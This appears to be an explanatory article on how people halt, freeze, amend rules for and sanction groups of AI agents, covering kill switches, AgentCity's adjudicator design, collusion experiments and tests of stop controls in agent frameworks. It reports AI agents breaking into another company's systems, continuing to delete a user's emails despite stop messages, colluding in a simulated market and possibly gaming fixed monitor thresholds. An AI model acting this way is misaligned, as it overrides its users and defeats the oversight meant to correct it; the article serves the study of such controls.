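# Override and intervention mechanisms for multi-agent AI systems: freezing agents, amending constitutions and timing of human action

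## Groups of AI agents and the powers people keep over them

Override and intervention mechanisms let people halt AI agents, change the rules those agents follow, or penalize the agents or their owners. Some are software, such as a stop button in the program that runs an agent. Others are institutional, such as a marketplace's power to expel a trader or a regulator's power to suspend a service. The subject has become pressing because companies now run agents in large groups, often alongside agents owned by others, and a control that works on one agent may have little effect on two hundred that pass work to one another.

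### Agents and agent collectives

A language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot, only produces text. An *agent* is an AI model connected to software that lets it act over many steps, for example by running code or sending messages. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes that software as a loop in which the system observes its surroundings, plans, calls a tool, updates its memory and checks the outcome.

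Programmers call the software around the model a *harness*. Joshi (2026) treats the model's reply as a request in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of design decisions drawn mainly from one desktop program that Joshi built. The harness determines whether to carry out the request, and what happens when the network drops or a person presses Stop. People can therefore control an agent without having to persuade the model. The legal scholar Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that the harness is conventional software, and that revoking a password or cutting a connection will stop it whatever the model writes.

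A café owner might let an agent keep the shelves stocked. When coffee runs low, the agent asks a roaster's sales agent for a price, bargains a little, and adds milk from a dairy to the same delivery. A payment company's agent moves the money, and a carrier's agent books the van. The agents deal with each other through an online marketplace that has its own rules. The designers of AP2, a payment protocol for agents, expect this kind of trade, including price negotiation and orders bundled across several sellers.

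The café's agent and its trading partners are an *agent collective*, a group of agents that exchange messages, share resources or divide up tasks, whether or not anyone planned it. Nobody designed this one as a whole; it formed when the order went out, and it grows if the café's agent starts a helper agent to compare prices. A collective can also form against its operator's intentions, as when OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation built a shared message board in July 2026 and broke into another company's systems.

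### What each power changes

An *override* is a human action that takes precedence over what the agents have decided or are doing. An *adjudicator* is a person with authority to review the evidence and use override powers. The café's owner is the adjudicator, at least for the café's own agent. A faulty stock count could lead that agent to reorder coffee every few minutes.

The mildest remedy is a *freeze*, a reversible halt that keeps the agent's state so that someone can inspect it and resume the work. When the café's agent is frozen, it places no further orders, but the roaster still fills the existing ones, the payments settle, and the vans set off. To *unfreeze* the agent means to let it resume, with or without changed instructions. If the owner skips the inspection, the restarted agent will still have the wrong stock count.

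*Termination* ends the agent's run for good. It doesn't stop anything more in the outside world than a freeze does, and the owner may lose the half-finished reasoning that would explain the error. Ending a run also doesn't prevent a new one. The kill switch described in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, a report on a security company's product, therefore ends the agent where it runs, blocks it from launching again and cuts its network access.

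An *emergency stop* halts a whole task or collective. Perez cites a machinery standard under which such a stop needs a single human action and overrides every other function. On the marketplace, that action would have to reach the agents of the café, the roaster, the dairy, the payment company and the carrier. It would also affect every other shop they serve, and IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the same worry about critical services that depend on an AI model. An abrupt halt can also do damage. Chemical plants shut down in a fixed order because the running process controls heat and pressure, and a carrier's agent that stops mid-route leaves milk warming in a van.

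People have two further powers, one over rules and one over incentives. The *constitution* of a collective is its highest set of rules, which the agents' ordinary decisions cannot change. An *amendment* is a change to the constitution made by a fixed procedure. If the marketplace lowers the sum an agent may spend without its owner's approval from €500 to €200, every agent keeps trading, and the new limit applies from the day the change takes effect. Orders placed under the old limit stand unless the amendment provides otherwise. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), a blockchain design for agents with different owners, reserves constitutional changes for humans.

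A *sanction order* imposes a cost on an agent or its owner, such as a lost deposit, a lower reputation score or exclusion. If the roaster's agent is found to have padded its invoices, the marketplace might keep the roaster's deposit, but the agent can go on selling that afternoon. Losing the deposit gives the owner a reason to fix or withdraw the agent, which is too slow for an error that is getting worse by the minute. It also requires agreement on who should pay, and MIT IDE's *AI agents want to shop for you* describes continuing negotiation over whether and how existing rules on refunds and fraud liability apply when agents do the buying.

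None of the six undoes what agents have already done. Messages sent, payments made and records changed stay as they are until somebody reverses them one by one. Perez calls these lasting effects the blind spot of stop.

### How long a stop takes

*Time to effect* is the time from the start of harmful behaviour until a human decision stops it. It has four parts: noticing the behaviour, deciding what to do, sending the order, and waiting for it to take effect.

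People can be slow to notice a problem because they see so little of what the agents do. Agentic AI Foundation's *How does agentic commerce work* observes that an agent may buy digital services from other agents while the person who assigned the task never sees a checkout screen. The café owner might learn of the problem when the third van arrives. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga told Cybernews that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop. Automatic monitors can help a good deal. Perez cites an experiment in which a simple monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened, but one experiment is weak evidence that monitors would do as well on a busy marketplace.

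People who have noticed a danger may still not act. In February 2026, an escalator at a Massachusetts transit station caught a man by his clothing. In Perez's account, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and none pressed the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents cannot prove that the campaign made the difference, but they show that much of the delay can occur between seeing a hazard and reaching for a working button. Trained professionals hesitate too. Pilots perform the required go-around in only about 3% of unstable landing approaches.

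The order then has to reach the right place, and the recipient has to verify that it comes from someone entitled to give it. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had merely changed a display name to match the owner's. Checking identity takes time, but without that check, anyone who can send a stop order can sabotage the collective.

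Whether a halt has worked depends on when an action counts as done. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, sets that moment at the point after which the tool can no longer revoke the action on its own, such as the request that captures a payment. An *in-flight action* is one already started or sent when the order to stop arrives, and it may pass that point afterwards. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) uses a strict test for a single agent. The experimenters deliver a halt during a routine server check and count the agent as stopped only if it issues no further command. Builders find this hard to guarantee even in their own software. Joshi's harness passed a scripted test of the core rule, that no new tool call or model request may follow a stop, but it failed the broader checklist item on stopping when Joshi scored it.

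A simple product gives the scale of what happens in the meantime:

actions before the stop = number of agents × actions per agent per minute × total delay in minutes

If the marketplace has 200 agents, each taking 3 actions a minute, a 10-minute delay allows 200 × 3 × 10 = 6,000 actions. These inputs are invented, but the arithmetic helps show where to save time. If noticing the problem takes 6 of the 10 minutes, deciding what to do takes 2, and sending the command and having it take effect each take 1, then a better kill switch would roughly halve the last two steps and prevent about 600 actions. An alarm that halves the time to notice would prevent 1,800.

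The formula assumes a constant number of agents. If agents start helpers and the collective doubles every five minutes, the same ten minutes allow about 13,000 actions. It also doesn't account for how serious each action is. Most of the 6,000 might be harmless price enquiries, but a single one might empty the café's account.

### Why a collective is harder to stop than one agent

Freezing one of the 200 agents leaves the other 199 working, at a combined 597 actions a minute. They can still carry out tasks the frozen agent has already passed on. By the time the café owner intervenes, the roaster's agent has the coffee order and the carrier's agent has the delivery.

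Even a single agent is spread over multiple machines and companies. Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running system, but each has a gap.

| Where the halt falls | Who usually controls it | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions the model has already issued |
| The agent's access to tools and services | The business using the agent | Retries, or the same task by another route |
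| The server running the agent's program | That business or its cloud company | A fresh copy of the program on another server |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The program itself, with tool calls outstanding |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Processors already in use, since export controls govern only their acquisition |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects on outside systems; the logs may be damaged |

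In a collective with several owners, most of these rows repeat for every member.

Message delays add to the difficulty. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, a cancellation notice may arrive after the work is complete. The receiving server may ignore the notice if it does not recognise the request, has already finished it or cannot cancel it. These rules are sensible for a network with delays, but they mean the café owner can send "cancel" and still have the order go through.

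Separate ownership limits what anyone can see as well as what they can command. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is designed to let independent agents cooperate without access to each other's internal state. This protects the roaster's business secrets but also prevents the café owner from checking whether the roaster's agent has stopped. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page on cancelling another agent's task, tells programmers to expect no more updates on the task if the agent supports cancellation, but an agent could stop sending updates without stopping work.

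When no one has authority over the whole system, stopping it depends on voluntary cooperation. Perez cites as a precedent the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet address registries and service providers had to work together to contain it, and one participant recalled that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

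A *corrigible* agent accepts correction and shutdown by the people entitled to order them. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group of agents can fail to be corrigible even if each member is. If that is right, testing agents one at a time will miss some failures. A commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, therefore recommends stand-down drills for agents working as a team, in which the organisation checks that the agents have lost access to its systems and are doing nothing.

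Two hundred agents that belong to one company and send every request through one gateway may be easier to halt than five that belong to five companies, so size alone is not the obstacle. A specialist interviewed by IT Brew suggests giving agents credentials that expire, so that access ends unless someone renews it. A slow human decision then leads to lost work rather than further harm, which is usually preferable, although perhaps not in a hospital.

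### Four questions for any override

The same four questions apply to a stop command in software, a halt in share trading and a court order. They are who may act, what stops, how fast it stops, and what permits a restart.

It is often unclear who has the authority to stop an agent before anything goes wrong. When an agent comes built into purchased business software, IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's head of technology gets to stop it. People also need to specify exactly what to stop, since "the agent" might mean the model, its access to the payment system or the whole chain of orders. The useful measure of speed is the full time until the stop takes effect, and a vendor's claim of an instant shutdown covers only the last part or two of that time. Perez would also ask what evidence should justify a stop, since that largely determines how long the decision takes.

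Rule-makers have neglected restarting more than any other step. Before unfreezing the café's agent, somebody should correct the stock count, cancel the surplus orders and confirm that the roaster's agent has registered the cancellations. Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance, including statutes, technical standards and company policies, and found none that specifies who may authorise a return to service or what evidence they need.

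## Who may change the rules agents follow, and when a change takes effect

Freezing an agent does not repair a bad rule. If the marketplace's €500 spending limit is too high, the next agent with a faulty stock count will cause the same trouble until the limit is amended. The designers must decide beforehand who can amend it, how many people must agree and how soon the new limit applies. A quick procedure helps in an emergency, but it also helps anyone who steals or buys the power to use it.

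### AgentCity's Rules Hub

AgentCity, the blockchain design by Ruan and Zhang, has two groups of rules. Agents vote on the ordinary ones, such as how to divide a job into tasks and what budget and deadline to give each task. A proposal needs at least five sponsors, 60% of the agents must take part in the vote, and software rejects any result that conflicts with the constitution. Only humans set the constitutional rules, so agents cannot change the standards by which others judge them. These rules cover the deposits agents must post, how quickly reputations change, and the thresholds at which software freezes an agent automatically.

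A human adjudicator amends a constitutional rule through a web form called the Rules Hub, in four steps:

1. The adjudicator names the setting, gives its old and new values with a written justification, and states whether the change covers every job (a "mission") or only one.
2. The adjudicator signs the request with a private key held on a separate device, so a stolen web password is not enough.
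3. A program on the blockchain checks that the signature belongs to a registered adjudicator, that the adjudicator has no agent taking part in an affected mission, that the new value falls within a permitted range, and that no running mission has locked the setting.
4. The program writes the new value into every part of the system that uses it and records the change publicly.

The permitted ranges exclude absurd values but still allow large changes. The threshold for an automatic freeze is two standard deviations from an agent's usual output by default and can go up to five. If outputs followed a bell curve, the software would then flag about one normal output in 3.5 million instead of one in 44. The number of freezes that triggers an emergency stop can rise from three to ten. Ruan and Zhang mark both settings as high-risk, yet changing either takes the same four steps as changing a bidding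 deadline, and an adjudicator could raise both to their maximum in two requests.

The procedure has no notice period, and the table of adjustable settings doesn't list one, although it does list time limits for bidding, agents' proposals and human reviews. A change that passes the checks takes effect immediately unless a lock delays it. Some blockchain votes, by contrast, have a timelock, a compulsory wait before an approved change takes effect. An agent's owner in AgentCity would learn of a new rule from the public log, after the rule had taken effect.

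The lock keeps some settings fixed during a mission. Ruan and Zhang give one example, the number of times agents may rework a failed job (three by default), but their table does not show which other settings are locked. The lock is arguably fairer to agents, because one that bid for work and posted a deposit under one set of rules can reasonably expect to finish under them.

In an emergency, though, the lock makes amendment useless. Suppose agents are calling a tool far too often, and the cap on tool calls has locked at a high value. An adjudicator can't lower the cap until the mission ends, and has to freeze the agents or call an emergency stop instead. Terminating the mission would release the lock, but AgentCity's termination procedure also takes part of the deposit of every working agent whose task is under way or has failed. Agents that obeyed the rules could lose money because the adjudicator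 wanted to change them. Freezing first and amending later costs less. The wait for the mission to end might be short, since Ruan and Zhang's example of an eight-task mission takes about 40 seconds. It could also run to days, because operators may allow up to 24 hours for a human review.

It is also unclear what happens to a request that the lock blocks. The check rejects it, but according to a comment beside the check, the change takes effect when the next mission starts. If the software simply rejects the request, someone must remember to resubmit it, or the next mission could begin under the rule that caused the trouble.

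### One signature and a panel of seven

AgentCity's update procedure requires one signature to make a change. Elsewhere in the paper, Ruan and Zhang describe a five-person team that decides constitutional changes by majority vote, but the procedure does not implement this. The table of settings defines the default "adjudicator quorum" of seven as the number of adjudicators who must be registered before a mission can go ahead, not the number who must agree to a change. Clearing an emergency stop takes at least two adjudicators, so, as written, restarting the system requires more people than rewriting the thresholds that stop it.

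A rotation rule gives some protection, because no adjudicator may be the sole approver of more than two consecutive decisions of the same type. Two decisions would still be enough to loosen both of the high-risk settings above. The design also deliberately lets a designated senior adjudicator act alone when fewer than half of the panel are available and free of conflicts of interest. The system flags the action for a later audit.

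Bribery costs less when a change needs one adjudicator's signature instead of a majority. Each adjudicator posts a deposit, and in the production version the deposits together equal the value of the mission. For a $100,000 mission with seven adjudicators, each deposit is $14,286. Ruan and Zhang reason that an attacker would have to compensate five adjudicators for their lost deposits, at a cost of at least $71,429, and would therefore rarely find bribery worthwhile. But an attacker who wanted only to amend the constitution would need one signature, which by the same reasoning would cost about $14,286. The higher cost protects the constitution only if the software requires five signatures for an amendment.

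The panel polices itself in two ways. The first is a minimum size:

smallest permitted panel = 2f + 1

Here f is the number of corrupt adjudicators the system should be able to tolerate. If f is two, the panel must have at least five members, so that three honest ones outnumber the two corrupt ones. The software rejects any smaller panel size.

The other is a vote to remove a member, which any adjudicator can call. Removal takes two-thirds of the panel, rounded up, and the removed member loses the deposit. On a panel of five, the minimum size, three honest members can outvote two corrupt ones but lack the four votes needed to expel them. On a panel of seven, removal takes five votes, exactly the number of honest members. Ruan and Zhang therefore put the size needed for recovery at 3f + 1, which gives seven. If a third member of that panel turns corrupt, the four remaining honest members are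 one vote short.

Software called the watchdog is meant to cover that gap. It reviews the last 30 days of each adjudicator's decisions and raises an alert if the person has approved more than 95% of requests, approved more than 20 in a row, or weakened more than three settings. After two alerts about the same person, it freezes the whole system. Every adjudicator without an alert must then sign before work resumes. This rule stops a corrupt majority from lifting the freeze by itself, but it also means that one honest member who is unavailable can keep the freeze in place. For that reason, the freeze lasts at most 72 hours. The system then enters a restricted mode in which no new mission may start and running missions may finish their current task but not begin the next, so a mission with several tasks left still cannot be completed.

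A false alarm could therefore cost everyone three days of work or more. Ruan and Zhang estimate the risk by assuming that an honest adjudicator approves 85% of requests:

0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.039

They treat 3.9% as the chance of a false alert per adjudicator in each 30-day window, but it is the chance that 20 particular decisions are all approvals. An adjudicator who makes 100 decisions in the window has 81 places where a run of 20 could begin. Accounting for the overlap between those runs, the chance of at least one run of 20 approvals is about 43%. If seven adjudicators each make 100 independent decisions, there is about a 98% chance that at least one of them has such a run.

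A freeze needs two alerts, so Ruan and Zhang square the 3.9% to get a risk of about 0.15%, which is valid only if the alerts are independent. Someone with a long run of approvals is also more likely to pass the 95% mark, and if the software counts each further approval in the same run as a new anomaly, the second alert could come with the next decision. Ruan and Zhang warn that their estimates depend heavily on the assumed approval rate. They recommend setting the thresholds from observed behaviour and adding an investigation between the alert and the freeze.

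Both changes would help, but they leave the harder problem of telling honest adjudicators from corrupt ones by their approval rates. An honest adjudicator should approve nearly everything on a marketplace where agents behave well, so it will look suspicious. A corrupt one can avoid being flagged by either approval test if it rejects one harmless request in every fifteen.

Ruan and Zhang concede that no outside body governs the panel of adjudicators or reviews its decisions as a court might, so the main restraints are a public record and social disapproval. They also accept that the software cannot stop a panel from adopting a constitution that authorises harm. AgentCity is a specification with planned experiments, so there is no evidence yet of how real adjudicators would use these powers.

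### Rules that are harder to change than others

If every constitutional setting has the same amendment procedure, a bidding deadline is as hard to change as an emergency threshold. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) instead proposes two tiers of rules for buildings, where software agents increasingly control heating and energy use for tenants, owners and operators who want different things. People can easily revise the ordinary rules, which cover tariffs, comfortable temperature ranges and access rights. The *entrenched* rules take a more demanding procedure to amend. They govern how people create, amend and repeal ordinary rules, and they bind every agent admitted to the building, whoever made it.

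Ghoroghi's constitution determines what agents from many suppliers are permitted to do while they run. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, "constitution" instead refers to written principles that a single model uses to criticise and revise its own answers during training, which shapes what the model is inclined to do.

Ghoroghi treats the difficulty of amending rules as a design choice. The designer decides which tier each rule belongs in and how hard each tier should be to change. In a block of flats, for example, the operator might be free to adjust a night-time tariff in a day, while lowering the minimum winter temperature might need the tenants' agreement. AgentCity could adopt this approach with few additions. Its watchdog already counts changes that weaken a safeguard, so the Rules Hub could require one signature to tighten a threshold and five to loosen it.

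The case for entrenching rules rests on uncertainty about the future. A major energy refit has to pay off over about 25 years, and nobody can put a defensible probability on how fuel prices, the climate and the law may change in that time. Ghoroghi draws on the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who argued that people who disagree about a particular outcome may still agree on how to make such decisions, because they don't yet know which side they will be on. A landlord and a tenant who disagree about tonight's temperature might both accept a fair procedure for setting it next winter.

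The same ignorance is also a reason not to make rules hard to amend. A rule that suited the old conditions may permit failures in the new ones, and the harder it is to amend, the longer it does damage. Some repairs, such as fixing a boiler that fails in January, can't be delayed until the tenants vote. Either some official must have a separate emergency power, as in AgentCity, or the constitution must state in advance which rules give way in which kind of crisis. How to match classes of shock to levels of the constitution is one of the twelve research questions in Ghoroghi's agenda, and it is still unanswered.

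The proposal is more definite about enforcement. A digital twin, a computer model of the building that sensors keep up to date, would check the agents' commands before they reach the valves and switches and block any that break a rule. An amendment would therefore take effect when somebody loads it into the twin, whether or not the agents have read it. Blocking commands also avoids a weakness of fines, which work only if losing money changes an agent's behavior.

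But the twin is itself a model. Its sensors drift, and a badly calibrated twin could block heating that a tenant needs. Ghoroghi accepts this and argues only that an imperfect physical check is better than none. It remains unclear who would audit the twin and what someone could do after a wrongful block. The agenda describes a programme of work and reports no trial of this system.

### Agents that amend their own rules

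Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, tested what happens when agents write and amend their own constitution. Six agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, played in two teams of three. Every ten turns, the software eliminated the weakest performer.

The researchers used three simulated environments. In a gridworld, agents moved around a six-by-six grid for 80 turns, gathering materials for their team's building project, and could attack or rob one another. In a trading game of 40 turns, each agent held a private stock of goods and needed other goods to meet a private goal. In a public goods game, also of 40 turns, each agent received ten tokens a turn and chose how many to put into a shared pool, which the software multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. If all six agents put in everything, the pool grew from 60 tokens to 90 and each received 15. An agent that kept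 its ten tokens while the others put in all of theirs would finish the turn with 22.5. Agents could also spend tokens to punish one another, and each token spent took three from the target.

Some groups had no constitution. Others began with a blank one, and every ten turns each agent could propose up to two amendments. The agents voted at once, without debate, and a rule with more votes for than against applied from then on. The remaining groups played under a constitution that an automated search had evolved beforehand and that stayed fixed during play. Over 30 rounds of revision, the search had a language model write variants of the rules, tested them in simulated games and kept the best.

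To compare the groups, Niranjani and colleagues used a stability score:

S = 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C

P measures productivity, V the share of agents that survive and C the amount of conflict, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the software kept eliminating agents, the highest possible score was about 0.6. Each figure below is an average of ten runs. The last two rows come from a follow-up experiment that changed how much the shared pool grew or shrank.

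| Environment | No constitution | Amended by the agents | Evolved beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |
| Public goods, pool × 1.5 | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Public goods, pool × 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| Public goods, pool × 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The evolved rules clearly outperformed the alternatives in the gridworld and the original public goods game. In trading, no method made a reliable difference, perhaps because a good bargain depends on what the other party needs, which no general rule can specify.

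The follow-up is more relevant to amendment. In 90 of the 180 runs, the researchers varied the multiplier but kept the evolved constitution, which required every agent to contribute all ten tokens each turn. At a multiplier of 0.75, six full contributions shrink from 60 tokens to 45, so each agent gets back 7.5 of its ten. The sensible policy is then to contribute nothing, and the evolved constitution went from best to worst. The agents that wrote their own rules could see the new multiplier, and they scored highest.

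A fixed constitution can do harm when conditions change, even if it was excellent at first, and the amount of harm depends on how soon someone replaces it. The agents could amend their rules every ten turns. A new search would take far longer. One simulation lasted between 1.5 and 2.5 hours, so thirty would take two to three days if the search tested one candidate at a time. Niranjani and colleagues suggest starting with evolved rules and letting agents amend them. That seems sensible where a bad amendment does little damage, though it gives agents a power that AgentCity reserves for people.

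The comparison somewhat favored the evolved rules. They applied from the first turn, whereas the deliberating agents had to play ten turns before they could adopt anything. The researchers also seem to have picked each evolved constitution for its average score over the same ten random starting points used in the comparison. The gap in the public goods game is probably too large for that to explain, since the lowest evolved score was well above the highest score from deliberation.

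Niranjani and colleagues report that deliberating agents never proposed punishment in 30 runs, while evolution discovered it, and they infer that a self-governing group is reluctant to penalise its own members. But according to their appendix, 29 of the 30 constitutions the agents wrote contained penalties of some kind, such as a cut in an agent's share of resources. The punishment they never proposed was *costly peer punishment*, in which one agent pays to reduce another's wealth. Ten of the 30 runs took place in the trading game, which had no such action. In the public goods runs, no agent spent any tokens on punishment under any constitution. The threat of punishment may have made agents comply, or the instruction to contribute ten tokens may have been enough by itself. A run with the punishment rule deleted would help to distinguish these explanations.

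The penalties that the agents did write had a more basic flaw. Under one rule, the system would "automatically" correct any contribution outside the permitted range, but no part of the simulation did this. Agents read the rule and then decided whether to comply.

### Whether written rules bind without penalties

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested whether a written prohibition works without enforcement. They placed language models in a simulated Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises:

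price = α − total output ÷ β

Here α is the price at which customers would buy nothing, and β determines how quickly extra output lowers the price. Two firms, both prompted to maximise long-run profit, sold the same two products. They could not talk to each other, but each saw up to 30 rounds of past prices, quantities and profits, and kept written notes on its plans.

Firms in such a market can collude without communicating. If each gives up one product and leaves it to the other, both become monopolists. The experiment followed an earlier one by Lin and colleagues, who set α at 100 and β at 2 and gave each firm a cost of $40 a unit for one product and $50 for the other, with the costs reversed for its rival. With these values, competing firms would together produce about 73 units of each product at a price of about $63, and each firm would earn about $1,444 a round. If they divided the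 market, each would sell only 60 units of the product it makes more cheaply, but at $70, and would earn $1,800 a round, about $356 more than by competing.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three arrangements. In the first, firms had no rules against collusion. In the second, every prompt included a constitution that prohibited coordinating output, dividing markets and restricting production, and that warned of possible monitoring, but firms faced no penalty for disobeying it. In the third, software monitored the market and imposed penalties, and each firm's prompt included notices of its current standing.

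The monitoring software used fixed statistical tests and no language model. It looked for firms that changed their output in step, products with one dominant supplier, and firms that concentrated on one product. It measured dominance by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares. With two firms, the sum is 0.5 when they split a product's market equally and 1 when one firm has it all.

A first violation brought a warning and no fine. Repeated violations led to fines of 35%, then 75%, then 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. After that, the firm was suspended from the market for a period such as five rounds. A firm earned a credit after two consecutive rounds without a violation and could use it to lower its fine by one level. The software did not allow this reduction while one firm still dominated a product too heavily.

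The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, first with the same model running both firms and then in mixed pairs. They ran each of the six combinations 15 times under each arrangement, for a total of 90 runs per arrangement. They graded each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion) by comparing it with the competitive outcome.

| Result over 90 runs | No rules | Written constitution only | Monitoring and penalties |
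|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average grade (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

With the constitution, five fewer of the 90 runs ended in severe collusion, too small a difference to count as a reliable effect. Its effect also varied by model. The average grade fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast ran both firms, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini did. Monitoring and penalties lowered the average grade in all six combinations.

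Much of the effect seems to have come from firms breaking the rules, losing money and changing course, rather than just from reading about the penalties. Across the 90 runs, the software issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, with at least one enforcement action in 81 runs. It also rejected 244 requests for suspension because the firm's streak of coordination was still too short.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the result with a simple condition for deterrence:

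p × S ≥ Δπ

Here p is the chance that the monitor catches the firm and acts, S is the firm's expected loss if that happens, and Δπ is the extra profit from one round of collusion. With the figures above, Δπ is about $356. A single fine of 35% on a profit of $1,800 costs the firm $630, so it deters a firm that expects at least a 57% chance of being caught. A fine of the full $1,800 deters a firm that expects at least a 20% chance. A constitution with no enforcement has an S of zero, so it doesn't deter collusion however likely detection is.

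The condition is too lenient if enforcement is slow, because it compares the penalty with the gain from only one round. In the runs where the software acted, its first action took effect around the fifth round on average, and that action might be only a warning. By then, a firm that divided the market from the start could have gained about $1,780. Penalties have to be larger when enforcement takes longer, or a firm can profit from collusion even if the monitor always catches it eventually.

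The fines alone may not explain the difference. The notices in the third arrangement also advised firms to diversify across products to regain good standing, and reported their rival's status. The firms that read the constitution got the same text every round. A group with notices but no fines would separate the effects of the advice and the penalties. The monitor also tested for much the same patterns used to grade the runs, so a firm could improve its grade by learning what the monitor looked for. The researchers acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds. All three models date from 2025, and more capable ones might find forms of collusion that these tests miss, or might take a written prohibition more seriously.

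Anyone who amends the rules of an agent collective also has to update the software that enforces them. If a marketplace announces a €200 limit but its payment system still accepts €500, an agent under pressure to fill shelves may well ignore the limit.

In *Institutional AI*, each run with penalties began with a public file that fixed the thresholds, the fines and the routes back to good standing. Every entry in the enforcement log included a digital fingerprint of the file, so an auditor could tell which version of the rules a fine was based on. Nobody changed the file during a run, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues leave the rules for safe updates to future research. Those rules would need to cover cases already under way. For example, if an operator relaxed the limit on market dominance in round 20, a firm paying a 75% fine might comply with the new rule while still owing money under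 the old one.

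## Tests of pause and cancel commands in six agent frameworks

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who leads alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, could not stop the AI agent OpenClaw from deleting her emails. The agent was running on her Mac mini, and she was messaging it from her phone. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger *compaction*, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to fit the amount of text the model can read at once. Yue concluded that her instruction had been lost during compaction.

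A screenshot republished by Willison (2026) shows a command to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of mail to keep. At 6:00 p.m., Yue asked the agent what it was doing. PC Gamer reports that she also sent "do not do that" and several variants of "stop", but the deletions continued. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post that had close to 10 million views, according to *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026). She ran to the Mac mini and killed all the processes on it, which stopped the agent. By then it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, according to a message it sent later.

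OpenClaw aborts when it receives the single word "stop", but Yue never sent that word by itself, according to commenters cited by Tom's Hardware. Her messages went to the model as ordinary conversation. Release notes from OpenClaw (2026) for the version numbered 24 February list "please stop", "do not do that" and stop words in several other languages as newly recognised phrases. The phrase still has to be the whole message, so "stop deleting my email" would presumably still go to the model. Joshi considers it more reliable to make a stop a separate kind of request that is handled before others in the queue and identifies its sender.

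*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) examined how 17 widely used agent frameworks decide whether to take another turn. In 13 of them, the decision depends on the model's output, and the agent typically continues as long as the model requests another tool. A chat message asking such an agent to stop therefore works only if the model responds without requesting another tool. The researchers picked the 17 to cover the main products, so the proportion may not hold for frameworks in general.

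An agent's reply is poor evidence of whether it has stopped. After Yue killed the processes, OpenClaw produced an apology and a promise to get approval in future. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* sensibly scores whether an agent acknowledges a halt separately from whether it issues further commands.

### What pausing and cancelling should guarantee

A framework is a ready-made harness on which developers build their own agents. Most frameworks offer controls that don't depend on the model's cooperation. A developer can require a person's approval before an action, cancel a run or set a time limit. In July 2026 Khan, an independent researcher in London, tested whether these controls work. Khan first set out what a user would reasonably expect of them:

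- While a run waits for approval, none of the actions that need approval take place.
- A rejected action never takes place.
- When a run resumes, each action takes place at most once.
- After the framework reports that a run has been cancelled or has timed out, the run has no further effect on the outside world.

No vendor promises all of this in a formal specification. Khan inferred the expected behavior from the names of the controls and vendors' documentation, and leaves each framework's maintainers to decide whether a failure is a bug or a design choice. The distinction will matter little to a café owner who rejects a payment that has already gone out.

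All six frameworks are open source, and two of them, LangGraph and LangGraph.js, are versions of the same design in different programming languages. Khan chose the six to cover different ways of scheduling work and wrote the smallest program that could expose each failure. Plain functions replaced the model, so the results did not depend on a model's output. Each function wrote a line to a log at the moment it would have acted, and Khan decided beforehand which log patterns would count as failures. Every result recurred in at least three separate computing environments.

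| Framework | Parallel action during a pause | Action repeated on resumption | Action after cancellation | Action after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, in some tools | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, in some tools | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, in some tools | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, in some tools | No |
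| CrewAI | Has no approval step before an action | Not tested | Yes | Action lands, then the timeout is reported |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Four ways a payment can escape

Suppose the café's agent has to pay a roaster €900 and a dairy €150, and starts both payments in the same step. The developer has added one approval pause, meant to cover the whole order, but it holds only the branch of the program that pays the roaster. The dairy's payment goes through while the owner is still reading the request, so a rejection can't stop it.

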